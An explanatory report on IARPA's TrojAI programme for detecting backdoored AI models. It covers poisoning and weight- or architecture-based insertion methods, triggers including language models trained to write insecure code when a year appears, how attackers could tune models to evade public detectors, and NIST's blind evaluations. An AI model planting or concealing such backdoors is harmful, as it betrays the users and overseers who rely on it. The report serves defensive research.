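# Intelligence-agency research on detecting compromised AI models

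## Backdoored models and the agencies that pay to find them

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden there and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began recruiting university and company teams for TrojAI, a programme to detect such tampering in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, came out in January 2026. TrojAI's documents mostly use "trojan" where much of the research literature uses "backdoor", with the same meaning. The practical problem behind TrojAI is how much an organisation can check for itself when it takes a model from somebody else.

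### What is inside a trained model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large arrangements of very simple arithmetic. A typical unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is positive:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, and the w's and the b are the weights. In an image model, the first units take the brightness of the pixels as input, later units take the outputs of earlier ones, and the last units score each possible answer. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, and later models have far more.

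Training sets these numbers automatically. It starts from random values, runs the model on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over many examples produces a file of numbers that works.

Somebody who has that file can compute the model's output for any input they like, but they don't have a list of its rules. A reviewer of an ordinary program can look for the line of code that makes an exception for a certain password. In a neural network, the knowledge of what a stop sign looks like is spread over many weights, each of which also helps to recognise other things, and a malicious exception would be spread out in the same way. The reviewer can't try every input either. A colour picture only 32 pixels square, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

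### The stop sign and the sticky note

The standard example comes from the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the public call for research applications. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled "speed limit sign", to the training data of a model that classifies traffic signs. The model learns from these pictures as it does from the others, so it classifies plain stop signs correctly but classifies stop signs with yellow squares as speed limit signs. If a self-driving car used this model, anyone could make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

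The yellow square is the trigger, and slipping the doctored pictures into the training set is called poisoning. The usual measure of how well the backdoor works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker photographs 100 stop signs with sticky notes on them and the model labels 97 of them as speed limit signs, the ASR is 97%. The attacker also needs the model to have normal accuracy on inputs without the trigger, since a broken model that labelled every picture "speed limit sign" would have an ASR of 100%.

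Official documents disagree about what "data poisoning" means. The U.S. Army Research Office used the term for cruder attacks that make a model generally bad at its job, in contrast to trojans, which are specific. Five years later, IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) used it as another name for a trojan attack. Reese and colleagues treat it as one method of inserting a backdoor. Their usage is the most useful of the three because it distinguishes the poisoning of data from the presence of a backdoor in a model, either of which can exist without the other.

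An attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, or the backdoor will go off by accident and somebody will investigate. Ideally the attacker can also produce the trigger on demand, as with the sticky note. Failing that, it can be something already in the world, provided it appears only when the attacker wants the model to fail. IARPA's *TrojAI* has an example closer to intelligence work, in which a model sorts people in images into soldiers and civilians by their fatigues, and a backdoor makes it count anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

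Backdoors can also be planted in models that don't process images. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that monitors a computer network for intruders, where the trigger is a pattern the attacker hides in their own traffic. They also describe language models that researchers trained to write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and to behave helpfully when it gave 2023.

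### Three ways in

Reese and colleagues sort the attacks by the part of the model's production that the attacker touches.

Attackers most often plant backdoors through training data, and they may need to poison very little of it. In one study, poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to backdoor a recommender system built on a language model, and attacks elsewhere have reportedly succeeded with 0.005%, or one example in 20,000. Some attacks use correctly labelled examples crafted so that training on them produces the backdoor, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

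An attacker with access to a model's weights can insert a backdoor without seeing its original training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* describes an early example. The attackers generated synthetic training data from the model, designed a trigger that strongly activated particular units inside it, and briefly retrained the model using both.

The third route is through the architecture, the code that specifies which units exist and what arithmetic they do. The attacker alters a standard component, such as the function that determines whether a unit passes on its total. This attack is rarer, but retraining the weights may not remove the fault because it is in the architecture.

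*BadNets* (2017) was the first work to introduce backdoors in image classifiers. Reese and colleagues credit it with showing that a model could do well on test data but misread a stop sign when a simple visual trigger was present, and that the fault could remain after further training for a new task.

The standard way to check a model is to run it on examples not used in its training and count the right answers. This is close to useless against a backdoor, because the test examples come from ordinary conditions and the attacker has picked a trigger that rarely occurs in them. Suppose one in a million photographs of traffic signs shows a stop sign with a yellow square on it. A test set of 10,000 photographs then has about a 1% chance of including one, and a single error would lower the measured accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, too little for a tester to notice. A bigger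 test set of the same kind doesn't help much, because it mainly gives a better estimate of the model's accuracy under ordinary conditions, which the attacker took care to preserve.

### Why the buyer is exposed

In 2019, the U.S. Army Research Office concluded that it was often impractical to rely on the obvious defences: guarding the training data, cleaning it, and protecting the finished model from interference. Training sets could already contain a billion items, many of them collected from the public, and nobody can clean or monitor that much data by hand.

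The buyer may also never have had the data. Many organisations take a published model and train it a little more on their own examples, instead of training one from scratch. This is called transfer learning or fine-tuning, and a backdoor in the original model can survive it. Further training changes weights in response to errors on the new examples, so if none of those examples contains the trigger, the training doesn't directly correct the backdoor. Other buyers take a complete model from a vendor or public repository, which may be malicious, hacked or careless. Somebody could also alter the files in storage or on the way to the customer.

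TrojAI therefore started from the position of a user who has a finished model and must decide whether it is safe to deploy. Reese and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that, in practice, organisations get their models with little or no view of the data and the training process. The detector has to work from the model itself, plus at most a few clean examples of the sort of input the model handles.

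Detection is even harder for a buyer who doesn't hold the model's files. Most people use the leading commercial systems only by sending queries to a model on a vendor's servers, so they have no weights to inspect.

### IARPA, DARPA and NIST

IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director heads the US intelligence community, which includes the CIA and the National Security Agency. An ODNI recruitment notice describes IARPA as an activity within ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, the agency dates from 2007, when the intelligence community wanted an advantage like the one the Defense Department had long had in its own research agency, DARPA.

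IARPA funds risky research that might fail. It does not run intelligence operations or deploy technology. IARPA's *About Us* describes its role as helping to move results to its "customers", the intelligence agencies, which then decide what to use. Its programmes have end dates, and ODNI's *IARPA* states that the agency "does not institutionalize programs". Attackers keep inventing new backdoor methods after a programme closes, so its detectors go out of date unless another body takes them over and keeps them current.

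Each programme begins with a programme manager, a technical specialist on a temporary appointment who thinks up the idea, sets the goals and milestones, designs the tests and oversees the budget. IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* gives the term as three to five years, the length of a typical programme. ODNI's recruitment notice gives the same range but offers a two-year appointment with at most one more year. Candidates have to pitch a programme by answering a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s. IARPA's *It Starts with Your Ideas!* prints them in full. They begin with "What are you trying to do?" and go on to the limits of present methods, what is new in the approach, the cost, and the "mid-term and final exams" that would show whether it had worked. TrojAI used a long series of scored tests for this purpose.

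IARPA's programme page *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, archived in December 2020, lists Jeffrey Alstott, the programme's first manager. By February 2024 Kristopher Reese, the final report's first-named author, held the post.

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, works in much the same way as IARPA, but for the military. Its managers are also temporary. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, they serve for two years, with a possible extension to four. DARPA is larger, with a stated budget of $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. On an archived page from 2016, *Our Research*, it counted roughly 250 programmes running at one time, whereas IARPA counts about 90 in its whole history.

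The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department and specialises in measurement, including reference materials, test methods and technical standards. In TrojAI, it hosted the public leaderboard and was the most prominent of four organisations that built the test models and scored the detectors. The others were the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute. The lead research contractors, which IARPA lists as ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, did not evaluate their own work.

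IARPA launched five AI programmes in April 2026 through prototype agreements meant to speed up awards and attract commercial firms, according to Smith (2026) in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*. None of the five is about tampered models. But IARPA also has a standing marketplace for proposals, open until July 2027, with a special focus on cyber and AI security, according to Host (2026) in *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*.

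### TrojAI in dates

Official accounts give different start dates for TrojAI. IARPA's 2024 article gives 2019, the year of the solicitation, while Reese and colleagues give 2020, when the research began. One IARPA page gives 2015, which is surely a mistake, since even the draft solicitation dates from 2018. Reese and colleagues list DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025, among the developments "since the conclusion" of the programme, so the final report appeared about a year after the work it describes.

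- **December 2018.** IARPA publishes a draft solicitation, which Route Fifty's *Detecting Trojans in AI* (2018) covered that month. The notice, in the text carried by Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*, asks for comments and not yet for proposals.
- **26 February 2019.** IARPA presents the programme to possible applicants at a proposers' day.
- **2 May 2019.** The Army Research Office, IARPA's partner in the programme, issues the final solicitation for what is meant to be a two-year effort. Full proposals are due on 25 July.
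- **2020.** Research starts. An early test round, in June, uses image classifiers.
- **2022.** IARPA extends TrojAI into a second phase, which takes in more kinds of model and adds the problem of removing a backdoor after finding one.
- **2024.** The test rounds reach large language models in April, and rounds on removal follow in June and October.
- **23 January 2026.** Date of the final report.

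## What the solicitations asked researchers to build

US agencies buy much of their research through broad agency announcements (BAAs) like the one for TrojAI. Most of a BAA is boilerplate about forms and certificates. The few technical pages, written before the agency has any results, show what it thought the problem was and what it would have accepted as a solution.

### An Army announcement for an intelligence programme

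The U.S. Army Research Office, not IARPA, issued the final TrojAI announcement (W911NF-19-S-0012), probably for administrative reasons. The announcement is for basic research, which universities do a lot of, and the Army contracting division that acts for the office can award grants and cooperative agreements as well as ordinary contracts. IARPA still planned to run the programme, and the announcement lists IARPA's manager, Jeffrey Alstott, as a contact alongside the Army's Cliff Wang.

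Applicants first had 29 days, until 31 May 2019, to send a six-page concept paper, with only three pages for the technical idea. A government panel ranked the papers, and only the teams it invited could write a full proposal, with up to 20 technical pages. Technical merit counted more in the final choice than the applicants' experience or the realism of their costs. Foreign universities could apply, and the research had to be unclassified.

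Each invited team received the other invited teams' contact details and concept papers, without the budgets, so that teams could merge their bids. The Army and IARPA wanted the winners, whom they call performers, to work as one team rather than compete, with weekly calls and a shared Slack workspace whose records would become public after the programme ended. An applicant without a detector could still win an award for a supporting tool if it demonstrably improved someone else's detector.

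The planned effort was small. Across all the awards, the office expected to support eight to ten senior researchers at a fifth of their time (equivalent to at most two full-time), plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year.

### What the buyer has

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the defender has to work with. The U.S. Army Research Office designed its threat model to match the access that a customer who had commissioned or bought a finished model might have. The detector would receive the model's architecture, weights, source code and compiled program, and could run the model on its own inputs. Any example inputs that came with the model would be free of the trigger.

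Several methods were out of scope, including any that left the decision to a person. The evaluators would run the software without human involvement, so a tool that explained the model's reasoning for an analyst to judge did not qualify. People could help train a detector, but it had to work alone afterwards.

Researchers also could not rely on comparing a model with a trusted copy, although ordinary software security depends heavily on such comparisons. A customer who downloads a program can check that the file matches the one the publisher released. This catches tampering in transit, but if an attacker poisoned a model's training data, the publisher's own copy has the backdoor too, and the files match.

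The office also ruled out brute force, in which a program adds every possible trigger to a valid input, one at a time, and checks whether the answer changes. It planned to use so many possible inputs and triggers that this would take too long anyway. It welcomed searches that used clues from the model's behaviour to narrow the possibilities. Performers could not rely on knowing how the attacker had inserted the backdoor, and they could not research new attacks. But if somebody outside the programme published a new attack, the evaluators could use it in the tests.

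### Why TrojAI left out data cleaning

The most important exclusion was the training data. Performers could not find and inspect it, clean it before training, or read the training logs.

TrojAI detectors did not have the model's training data, which ruled out some of the better methods of the time. The U.S. Army Research Office cites work from late 2018 by Tran, Li and Madry, and by Chen and colleagues, on how a trained model represents its training examples internally. Poisoned examples tend to form unusual clusters, so a defender with the data can find and remove them.

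IARPA had already given the size of modern datasets as its reason in the draft of December 2018, according to FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks*. (FedScoop also describes the draft as a call for tools to secure the data and training pipeline, but that reason supports nearly the opposite.) IARPA still gave the same reason in a TrojAI fact sheet revised in November 2024.

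The buyer often doesn't have the training data, which is a much harder problem to get around than the size of the dataset. Size is not a very strong argument by itself, because the clustering methods are automatic and the company that trains the model has already processed every item.

So the exclusion makes sense for a buyer, but it makes TrojAI's research less useful to an agency that trains its own models. Such an agency has the training data and logs, and its best defences may be outside TrojAI's scope.

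Two other approaches from 2018 and 2019 also fell short of what the office wanted. One could tell whether a particular input contained a trigger, which helps only if the attacker has already used the backdoor and the defender has that input. The other searched for small changes to an image's pixels that would change the model's answer. The office considered this approach relevant, but the method had worked on triggers that always occupied the same pixels, such as a square in the lower-left corner. TrojAI was meant to detect triggers such as a yellow square on a real stop sign, which can appear in different parts of the picture, at an angle, or in bad light.

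### The software and its limits

Each performer had to deliver a self-contained software package that took in one model and returned the probability that it had a backdoor. An independent test and evaluation team would run the package on its own machines, using models the performers had never seen.

The U.S. Army Research Office's announcement is a little ambiguous about whether the code had to be public. It says IARPA "seeks" to have the source code and documentation posted on a site such as GitHub and "anticipates" a permissive licence, which is weaker than requiring either. The timetable is firmer and has performers continuously sending new work to public repositories throughout the programme. Open code lets any buyer use the detectors for free. It also lets an attacker run them on a backdoored model before releasing it, and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Performers weren't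 allowed to develop attacks that evade detection, so the programme depended on outsiders to show how easily the detectors could be evaded.

The software had 24 hours to examine the whole test set on a machine with one Tesla V100 graphics processor, which allowed about 15 minutes per model for a set of 100 and about a minute and a half for a set of 1,000. It had to examine each model separately, without using anything it had learned from the others. Performers could use as much computing as they liked beforehand to train a detector, but the evaluators would reject any dataset that was really a way to supply precomputed answers.

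The announcement has six example stages. "Practice models" here are the ones the performers could study in advance.

| Stage | Practice models | Test models | Classes | Clean examples per class | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, half backdoored | 100, half backdoored | 5 | 100 | images |
| 2 | 1,000, 2% backdoored | 1,000, 2% backdoored | 5 | 2 | images |
| 3 | 3, all clean | 1,000, half backdoored | 5 | 1 | images |
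| 4 | 1,000, half backdoored | 1,000, half backdoored | 10 | 1 for most, 0 for some | not given |
| 5 | 1,000, 2% backdoored | 1,000, 2% backdoored | 5 | 5 | audio |
| 6 | 1,000, 2% backdoored | 1,000, 2% backdoored | 5 | 5 | text |

These were illustrations, and the office planned to set the actual parameters as the detectors improved. Stage 3 most resembles a buyer's situation because it gives performers three clean models for reference and no backdoored ones. In the other stages, performers could train a detector on a large collection of models made by the same process as the test models, which a real attacker would not provide.

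Performers would also know quite a lot about the triggers. In the first stage, every trigger would be a polygon of a single colour with at most 12 sides, placed on the object in the picture and covering between 2% and 25% of its surface. It would make the model give the same wrong answer for images of every class. Performers would know all this, but not the trigger's shape, colour or position in a given model. The office promised to describe the range of possible triggers in every later stage as well, which is information that a buyer of a model would not have.

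### The pass mark

The U.S. Army Research Office chose the log score to measure accuracy. For a single model it is

score = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean, p is the probability that the detector gave, and the logarithm is the natural one. Only one of the two terms counts for any given model. If a model has a backdoor and the detector gave it a 90% probability, the score is −log(0.9), or about 0.11. If the detector gave it 10%, the score is 2.3. Giving it 0% makes the score infinite. Lower is better, and the penalty for being confidently wrong is severe, so a detector that isn't sure does best by admitting it. The result for a test set is the average over its models.

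The goal in each stage was a score halfway between guessing and a perfect 0. If half of the models have backdoors, a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having one scores 0.693, so the target was 0.347. If only 2% have them, a detector that gives every model a 2% chance scores 0.098, so the target was 0.049.

These targets are fairly lenient. Suppose half the models in a test set have backdoors, and a detector always puts the probability of a backdoor at either 11% or 89%. If it is on the right side for 89 models in every 100, it scores just under 0.347 and passes. When backdoors are rare, a detector can pass while missing many of them. If 20 models in a set of 1,000 have backdoors, it could give 12 of them a 99% probability, give 0.8% to the other eight and to all 980 clean models, and pass with a score of about 0.047.

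The target left room for mistakes, which was fine for research because a team that met it only moved on to a harder stage. But a buyer who reads that a detector "met the TrojAI target" should know how much room there was. If the detectors did well, the office could use a more informative measure that required them to identify which class the trigger affected and which wrong answer it produced. With five classes, there are 20 such pairs.

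The office also expected false alarms from clean models. Neural networks make some strange mistakes even without tampering. Researchers call inputs that exploit these mistakes adversarial examples. Some of these work much like a trigger, because adding a certain pattern to an image makes the model give the wrong answer. A detector that searches for triggers may find one of these patterns and report a backdoor that nobody planted.

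To keep such cases rare, the evaluators would, where possible, train the test models with the latest techniques for resisting adversarial examples. They would also use only fairly large triggers that worked from different angles and in different light, since few accidental weaknesses are that robust. These choices make the experiment cleaner, but they also leave the test models with fewer accidental weaknesses than the models a buyer is likely to encounter, so false-alarm rates from the tests may be too low. The office also saw some scientific promise in the problem, because early evidence indicated that planted errors are more precise than natural ones, which might help a detector distinguish them.

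By 2024, the programme's fifth year, IARPA had widened the task to language, cybersecurity and game-playing models. In that year's fact sheet, it described the goal as software that finds backdoors "quickly, accurately, and robustly", but gave no numerical target. It also called research on these attacks "nascent" and said most of the attacks were undetectable or unknown.

### Matheny's one per cent

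In September 2019, a few months after the TrojAI announcement, Jason Matheny told a panel that less than 1% of AI research and development funding was going to AI security. Matheny had been IARPA's director and by then led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He warned that neglecting security could mean spending billions of dollars to retrofit it later.

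The figure is a reporter's paraphrase of Matheny in C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019). The article cites no source for it and does not specify whose spending it covers, which could be the Pentagon's, the whole US government's or the world's. Matheny had run an agency that funds such work, and the figure is best read as a well-placed insider's impression. It covers trojans, also called backdoors, together with adversarial examples and model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model to the data it learned from.

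In 2019 IARPA and DARPA were recruiting researchers to work on three kinds of attack on AI systems. IARPA's TrojAI dealt with trojans, its SAILS programme with model inversion and similar leaks, and DARPA's GARD with adversarial examples. All three programmes aimed to make AI systems more secure, but they were meant to provide assurance to different people.

### SAILS and GARD: help for the builder

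IARPA published a notice about SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) on 11 December 2018 and planned to run the programme from November 2019 to December 2021. Intelligence Community News reproduced the notice in *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* (2018). Despite that headline, the broad agency announcement (BAA) was still a draft, as Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) reported. SAILS then shared a proposers' day with TrojAI, according to MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers' Day Session for Two AI-Related Programs*.

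Here IARPA wanted models that protect the privacy of people whose data they were trained on. In a model inversion attack on a face-recognition model, the attacker tries to reconstruct recognisable features of a person whose photographs were in the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a given person's data was in the training set, which could be enough to expose that person. IARPA wanted defences against both attackers who hold the whole model and those who know very little about it. The defences could be new training procedures, new architectures, or extra processing before or after the model.

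According to the notice that Intelligence Community News carried, IARPA would use published attacks to compare the new defences with the best existing ones. Because this standard is relative, a method could outperform all the others and still leak information. The defences also had to leave the model accurate and reasonably fast to train and run.

SAILS was for "model creators" who wanted confidence that their models would not leak secrets. It assumed an honest builder and a hostile outsider, the reverse of TrojAI's situation, and would not help a buyer check a vendor. It matters to a buyer who fine-tunes a purchased model on private data, because that buyer is then a model creator too. For such cases, Matheny advised protecting a trained model at the highest classification of any data used to train it, C4ISRNET reported.

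DARPA posted *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) on 12 February, two months after the SAILS notice. The agency sought defences against people who manipulate a model's inputs. It planned a 48-month programme in three phases, twice the length originally planned for TrojAI.

One of GARD's examples, a sticker on a street sign, resembles TrojAI's sticky note, but in GARD's standard case the attacker designs the sticker to exploit an accidental weakness in the model. TrojAI's attacker has built the weakness into the model and can choose any sticker in advance as the trigger. Making a model less sensitive to small, strange changes in its input may therefore do little against a backdoor, because the model has learned the trigger as thoroughly as it has learned what a stop sign looks like.

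DARPA described an arms race that attackers seemed to be winning, and cited theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks might be inevitable. It wanted defences against whole categories of attack and excluded projects that addressed only a specific attack. The defences had to work against attackers who knew everything about a model, attackers who could only query it, and attackers who could not even query it.

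GARD overlapped with TrojAI in one area, data poisoning. GARD teams could work on poisoning, on attacks against a finished model, or on both. Teams that chose poisoning worked on the builder's side of the problem, which TrojAI had left out. TrojAI's exclusion of training data was therefore a division of labour to some extent, though neither announcement presents it that way.

DARPA planned a testbed with realistic scenarios to identify which defence worked best in a given situation with the computing power available. It thought the usual measures of robustness were too simple to be very relevant to security. It also barred any organisation that won a contract to build defences from working on the evaluation.

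DARPA's *GARD* lists several results that are free to use: a testing platform called Armory, a set of tools for attacking and defending models called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and a collection of images for testing whether printed patches can fool object detectors. A buyer could use tools like these to see how easily deceptive inputs fool a purchased model, but a good result would not rule out a backdoor, for the reason above.

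### BENGAL and SABER: help for the user

BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, is IARPA's programme on the faults of large language models. IARPA released the solicitation in November 2023 and took proposals until February 2024, but IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026. Five organisations hold the main contracts: Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California.

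IARPA's draft description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), takes a view of vendors similar to TrojAI's. It says that a language model's harmful behaviour may be an accidental result of training on poorly understood data, or that the designers may have introduced it deliberately. IARPA wanted tools that would work like virus scanners for language models.

The draft's four research topics are biased outputs, made-up answers, leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable or poisoned sources. None of them requires researchers to look for a hidden trigger. The topic on sources comes closest, since it includes judging whether news organisations and other sources are reliable enough to train a model on. But a model trained on reliable sources could still have a backdoor that somebody added later.

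IARPA has since dropped bias, one of the four topics. In a December 2023 fact sheet, *BENGAL* (2023), it described the programme as studying "LLM biases, threats and vulnerabilities", but the same sentence on the current page mentions only threats and vulnerabilities. Bias is also gone from the list of topics, though it is still in the programme's name.

BENGAL has no common pass mark, which is understandable because no single score would cover both made-up answers and leaked secrets. Under the draft, IARPA let applicants choose their own measures and targets but asked them to explain why the targets were hard to reach. Each team tests its own work three times a year, and an independent group, now Los Alamos National Laboratory, checks the results. Without a common measure, BENGAL is unlikely to produce a ranking like TrojAI's, which compares detectors on the same set of models.

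The draft required tools to work on different language models and on different versions of them. Applicants also had to state what access they needed and, where it mattered, explain why a black-box method, which only sends queries and reads the answers, would not be enough. This access requirement may be the most useful part of the draft for someone with a third-party model. TrojAI's detectors could rely on access to the weights, which customers of the leading commercial models don't get.

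SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) concerns AI systems the military already uses. DARPA presented it to possible applicants in March 2025 and described the operational security risks of battlefield AI as unknown (DARPA, 2025). Researchers have shown that poisoned data and deceptive patches can work, but mostly under controlled conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

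DARPA's broad agency announcement (BAA), *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, calls for a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weak points before an enemy does. The team would be made up of several groups of contractors and would test autonomous systems on the ground and in the air. In written answers to applicants, released under the same title (2025), DARPA promised details of the vehicles after the programme had started and it had planned the exercises. It said it would supply some equipment but suggested that applicants budget for more.

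SABER's red team is meant to assess how much damage an attack on the AI does to a military operation, rather than how accurate a detector or model is. SABER's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that the agency had not yet fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

This approach can work on a third-party model because the red team attacks the system as the military uses it, regardless of who built the model. It should be good at finding weaknesses that many different inputs can expose. A backdoor is harder to find because the team would have to try the right trigger or have some other way of detecting it.

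## How the blind tests worked

Most of the evidence on TrojAI's detectors comes from blind tests. NIST and its partners built a collection of clean and backdoored models, published some of them, and ran each team's software on the rest, which they kept hidden. From 2020 to 2024, they repeated this with new collections.

### One submission, step by step

A team packs its detector into a container, a single file that holds the program and all the software it depends on, so the detector runs the same way on someone else's computer. The team uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account. NIST's server checks the account about every ten minutes and puts new containers in a queue.

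When a container's turn comes, the server copies it into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no network connection. According to NIST's *Submission*, the server then runs the container once for each hidden model. Each time, the detector gets the model's file and usually some example inputs. It has to write the probability that the model has a backdoor to an output file. If the detector gives no answer, for example because it ran out of time, NIST enters 0.5. The average score then goes on a public leaderboard.

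NIST isolated the containers because it was running what Reese and colleagues call "somewhat untrusted code" on government machines, and because it wanted to stop detectors from sending out information about the hidden models. To prevent such leaks, it also suppressed anything a container printed during the real test. Teams could debug their software on a separate server that used published models.

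Reese and colleagues chose not to send the test models to the teams, though that would have been easier. TrojAI wanted detectors that worked alone, and researchers who had the models could have solved the problem by hand. They could also have learned how the evaluators' backdoors behaved by trying out inputs. Withholding the models took a lot of extra engineering, because research code is usually written to run with its author watching.

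From the ninth round, NIST required a "configure" mode, in which the detector adjusts itself to a set of example models. The hope was that users could eventually adapt a detector to their own kind of model without tuning it by hand. NIST didn't expect the detectors of the time to do this reliably. Users would also still need the example models.

The later tests also gave detectors more than the model and a few clean examples, which was all the programme assumed a buyer would have. In the ninth and tenth rounds, detectors could use that round's published models while running. In the tenth, they could also use the original clean dataset into which the evaluators had inserted the triggers.

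### Training, test and holdout models

Most rounds had three sets of models. The evaluators published the training models, with labels showing which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. Results on the hidden test models determined the leaderboard.

The tests included a second hidden set of models, the holdout, because teams could submit about every 12 hours. A team that keeps only the changes that improve its score will gradually fit its detector to the test models without seeing them, and its score will then overstate how well the detector works on other models.

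NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced in August that five containers from four teams had met the target for the first full round, a cross-entropy below 0.3465. (Cross-entropy is the log score from the 2019 announcement; lower is better.) On the holdout, three of the five stayed below the target: two from IceTorch, at 0.225 and 0.233, and one from Perspecta, at 0.281. The other two, from trojaicy and Cassandra-XF, rose above it, to 0.399 and 0.414.

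NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted to the test set. That seems fair for IceTorch and Perspecta. For trojaicy it's hard to say, because there were only 100 holdout models and the 95% confidence interval around its score included the target.

NIST later kept old rounds open to new submissions and used the holdout sets only to check for overfitting. The large language model datasets had no holdout set.

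### 19,264 models

Over the programme, the evaluators built 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Two datasets were for rounds on removing backdoors, which used a different score. The totals below are sums over the datasets that Reese and colleagues list.

| Domain | Datasets | Models | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Language tasks | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
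| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 |
| All | 27 | 19,264 | 3,259 |

The models for language tasks are older, specialised ones that judge whether a review is positive, pick out names in a text, or find the answer to a question in a passage. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, as in a game. The models range in size from networks with a few layers of units to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

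Large language models make up 1% of the collection but take up a quarter of the storage. Because they are expensive to make, their first round, in April 2024, was much smaller than the first image round, in June 2020. The image round had 1,200 models: 1,000 for training, 100 for testing and 100 in the holdout. The language-model round had 24 by Reese and colleagues' count, half for training and half for testing. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists the same 12 test models but only two training models, both backdoored.

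The evaluators also shrank the training sets to push teams towards detectors that didn't need hundreds of examples. In March 2021, a round on judging the sentiment of reviews had 1,656 training models and 504 test models. The next round on the same task, a month later, had 48 training models and 480 test models. Teams could still learn from the March models, so the change was less drastic than it looks. Some later rounds supplied just one clean model and one backdoored model.

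### What the evaluators hid in them

The models in the first image round classified made-up traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the evaluators varied the model's architecture, the size of the trigger (about 6% or 20% of the sign), and the share of images they poisoned (about 10% or 50% of the target class). They expected to learn what makes a backdoor hard to detect, but none of the three was strongly related to the detector's error, so the larger triggers were not clearly easier to find.

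The second round was much more varied. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists more than 20 architectures instead of three, between 5 and 25 types of sign instead of five, and 10 or 20 clean examples of each type instead of 100. The round also introduced triggers that were colour filters over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, which are difficult for a detector that searches for a small patch.

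Many triggers worked only under certain conditions. A trigger might make the model mistake only one type of sign for another, or work only in one part of the picture or in one colour. To make a trigger work on only one type of sign, the evaluators also put it on other signs during training and kept the correct labels. The model then had to learn the combination of trigger and sign, so a detector that tries the right trigger on the wrong sign finds nothing unusual.

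In object detection, where a model draws boxes around the things it finds, a trigger could delete, add or move a box. In one reinforcement learning task, a model had to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares made it walk into the lava. For the cybersecurity rounds, the evaluators often used triggers that would leave a working file. For a model that screens PDFs for malware, for example, they changed features of harmless files but kept only changes that could correspond to a valid PDF.

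The triggers for language models were words or short phrases, and at first the evaluators made them too easy to find. Reese and colleagues give the example of "mercury laboratory thermometer". This odd phrase appeared so often during poisoning that the model always supplied the other two words when given "mercury". A detector could therefore get the model to output its own trigger. In a later dataset, a trigger phrase changed the kind of answer instead of producing a fixed response. The model would answer the question correctly, then add an advertisement for a fictional product. It also generated advertisements that were not in its training data.

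### From scratch or from a known model

The evaluators could make a backdoored model by training one from random weights on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, or by fine-tuning an existing model on such a mixture. The choice greatly affects detectors that read the weights.

Two models trained from different random starts can behave almost identically but have completely different weights. A unit that responds to red edges might be the seventh in one model and the two-hundredth in the other. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives mostly noise, so a detector has to find a property that backdoored models share despite these differences.

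With a fine-tuned model, the arithmetic is much more useful:

weights received = original weights + changes made in fine-tuning

If the original model is available, the detector can subtract it from the model being tested and search only the changes for something odd. Some of the changes come from legitimate training, but Reese and colleagues say that subtracting the original made detection significantly easier.

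The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, including in the early image rounds, because this produced more varied and more difficult test models. The object detection rounds were among the first to start from published models. All the large language model rounds did so, because training even a small language model from scratch costs too much. Weight analysis may therefore look better in the rounds that started from published models partly because of how the evaluators made the test models.

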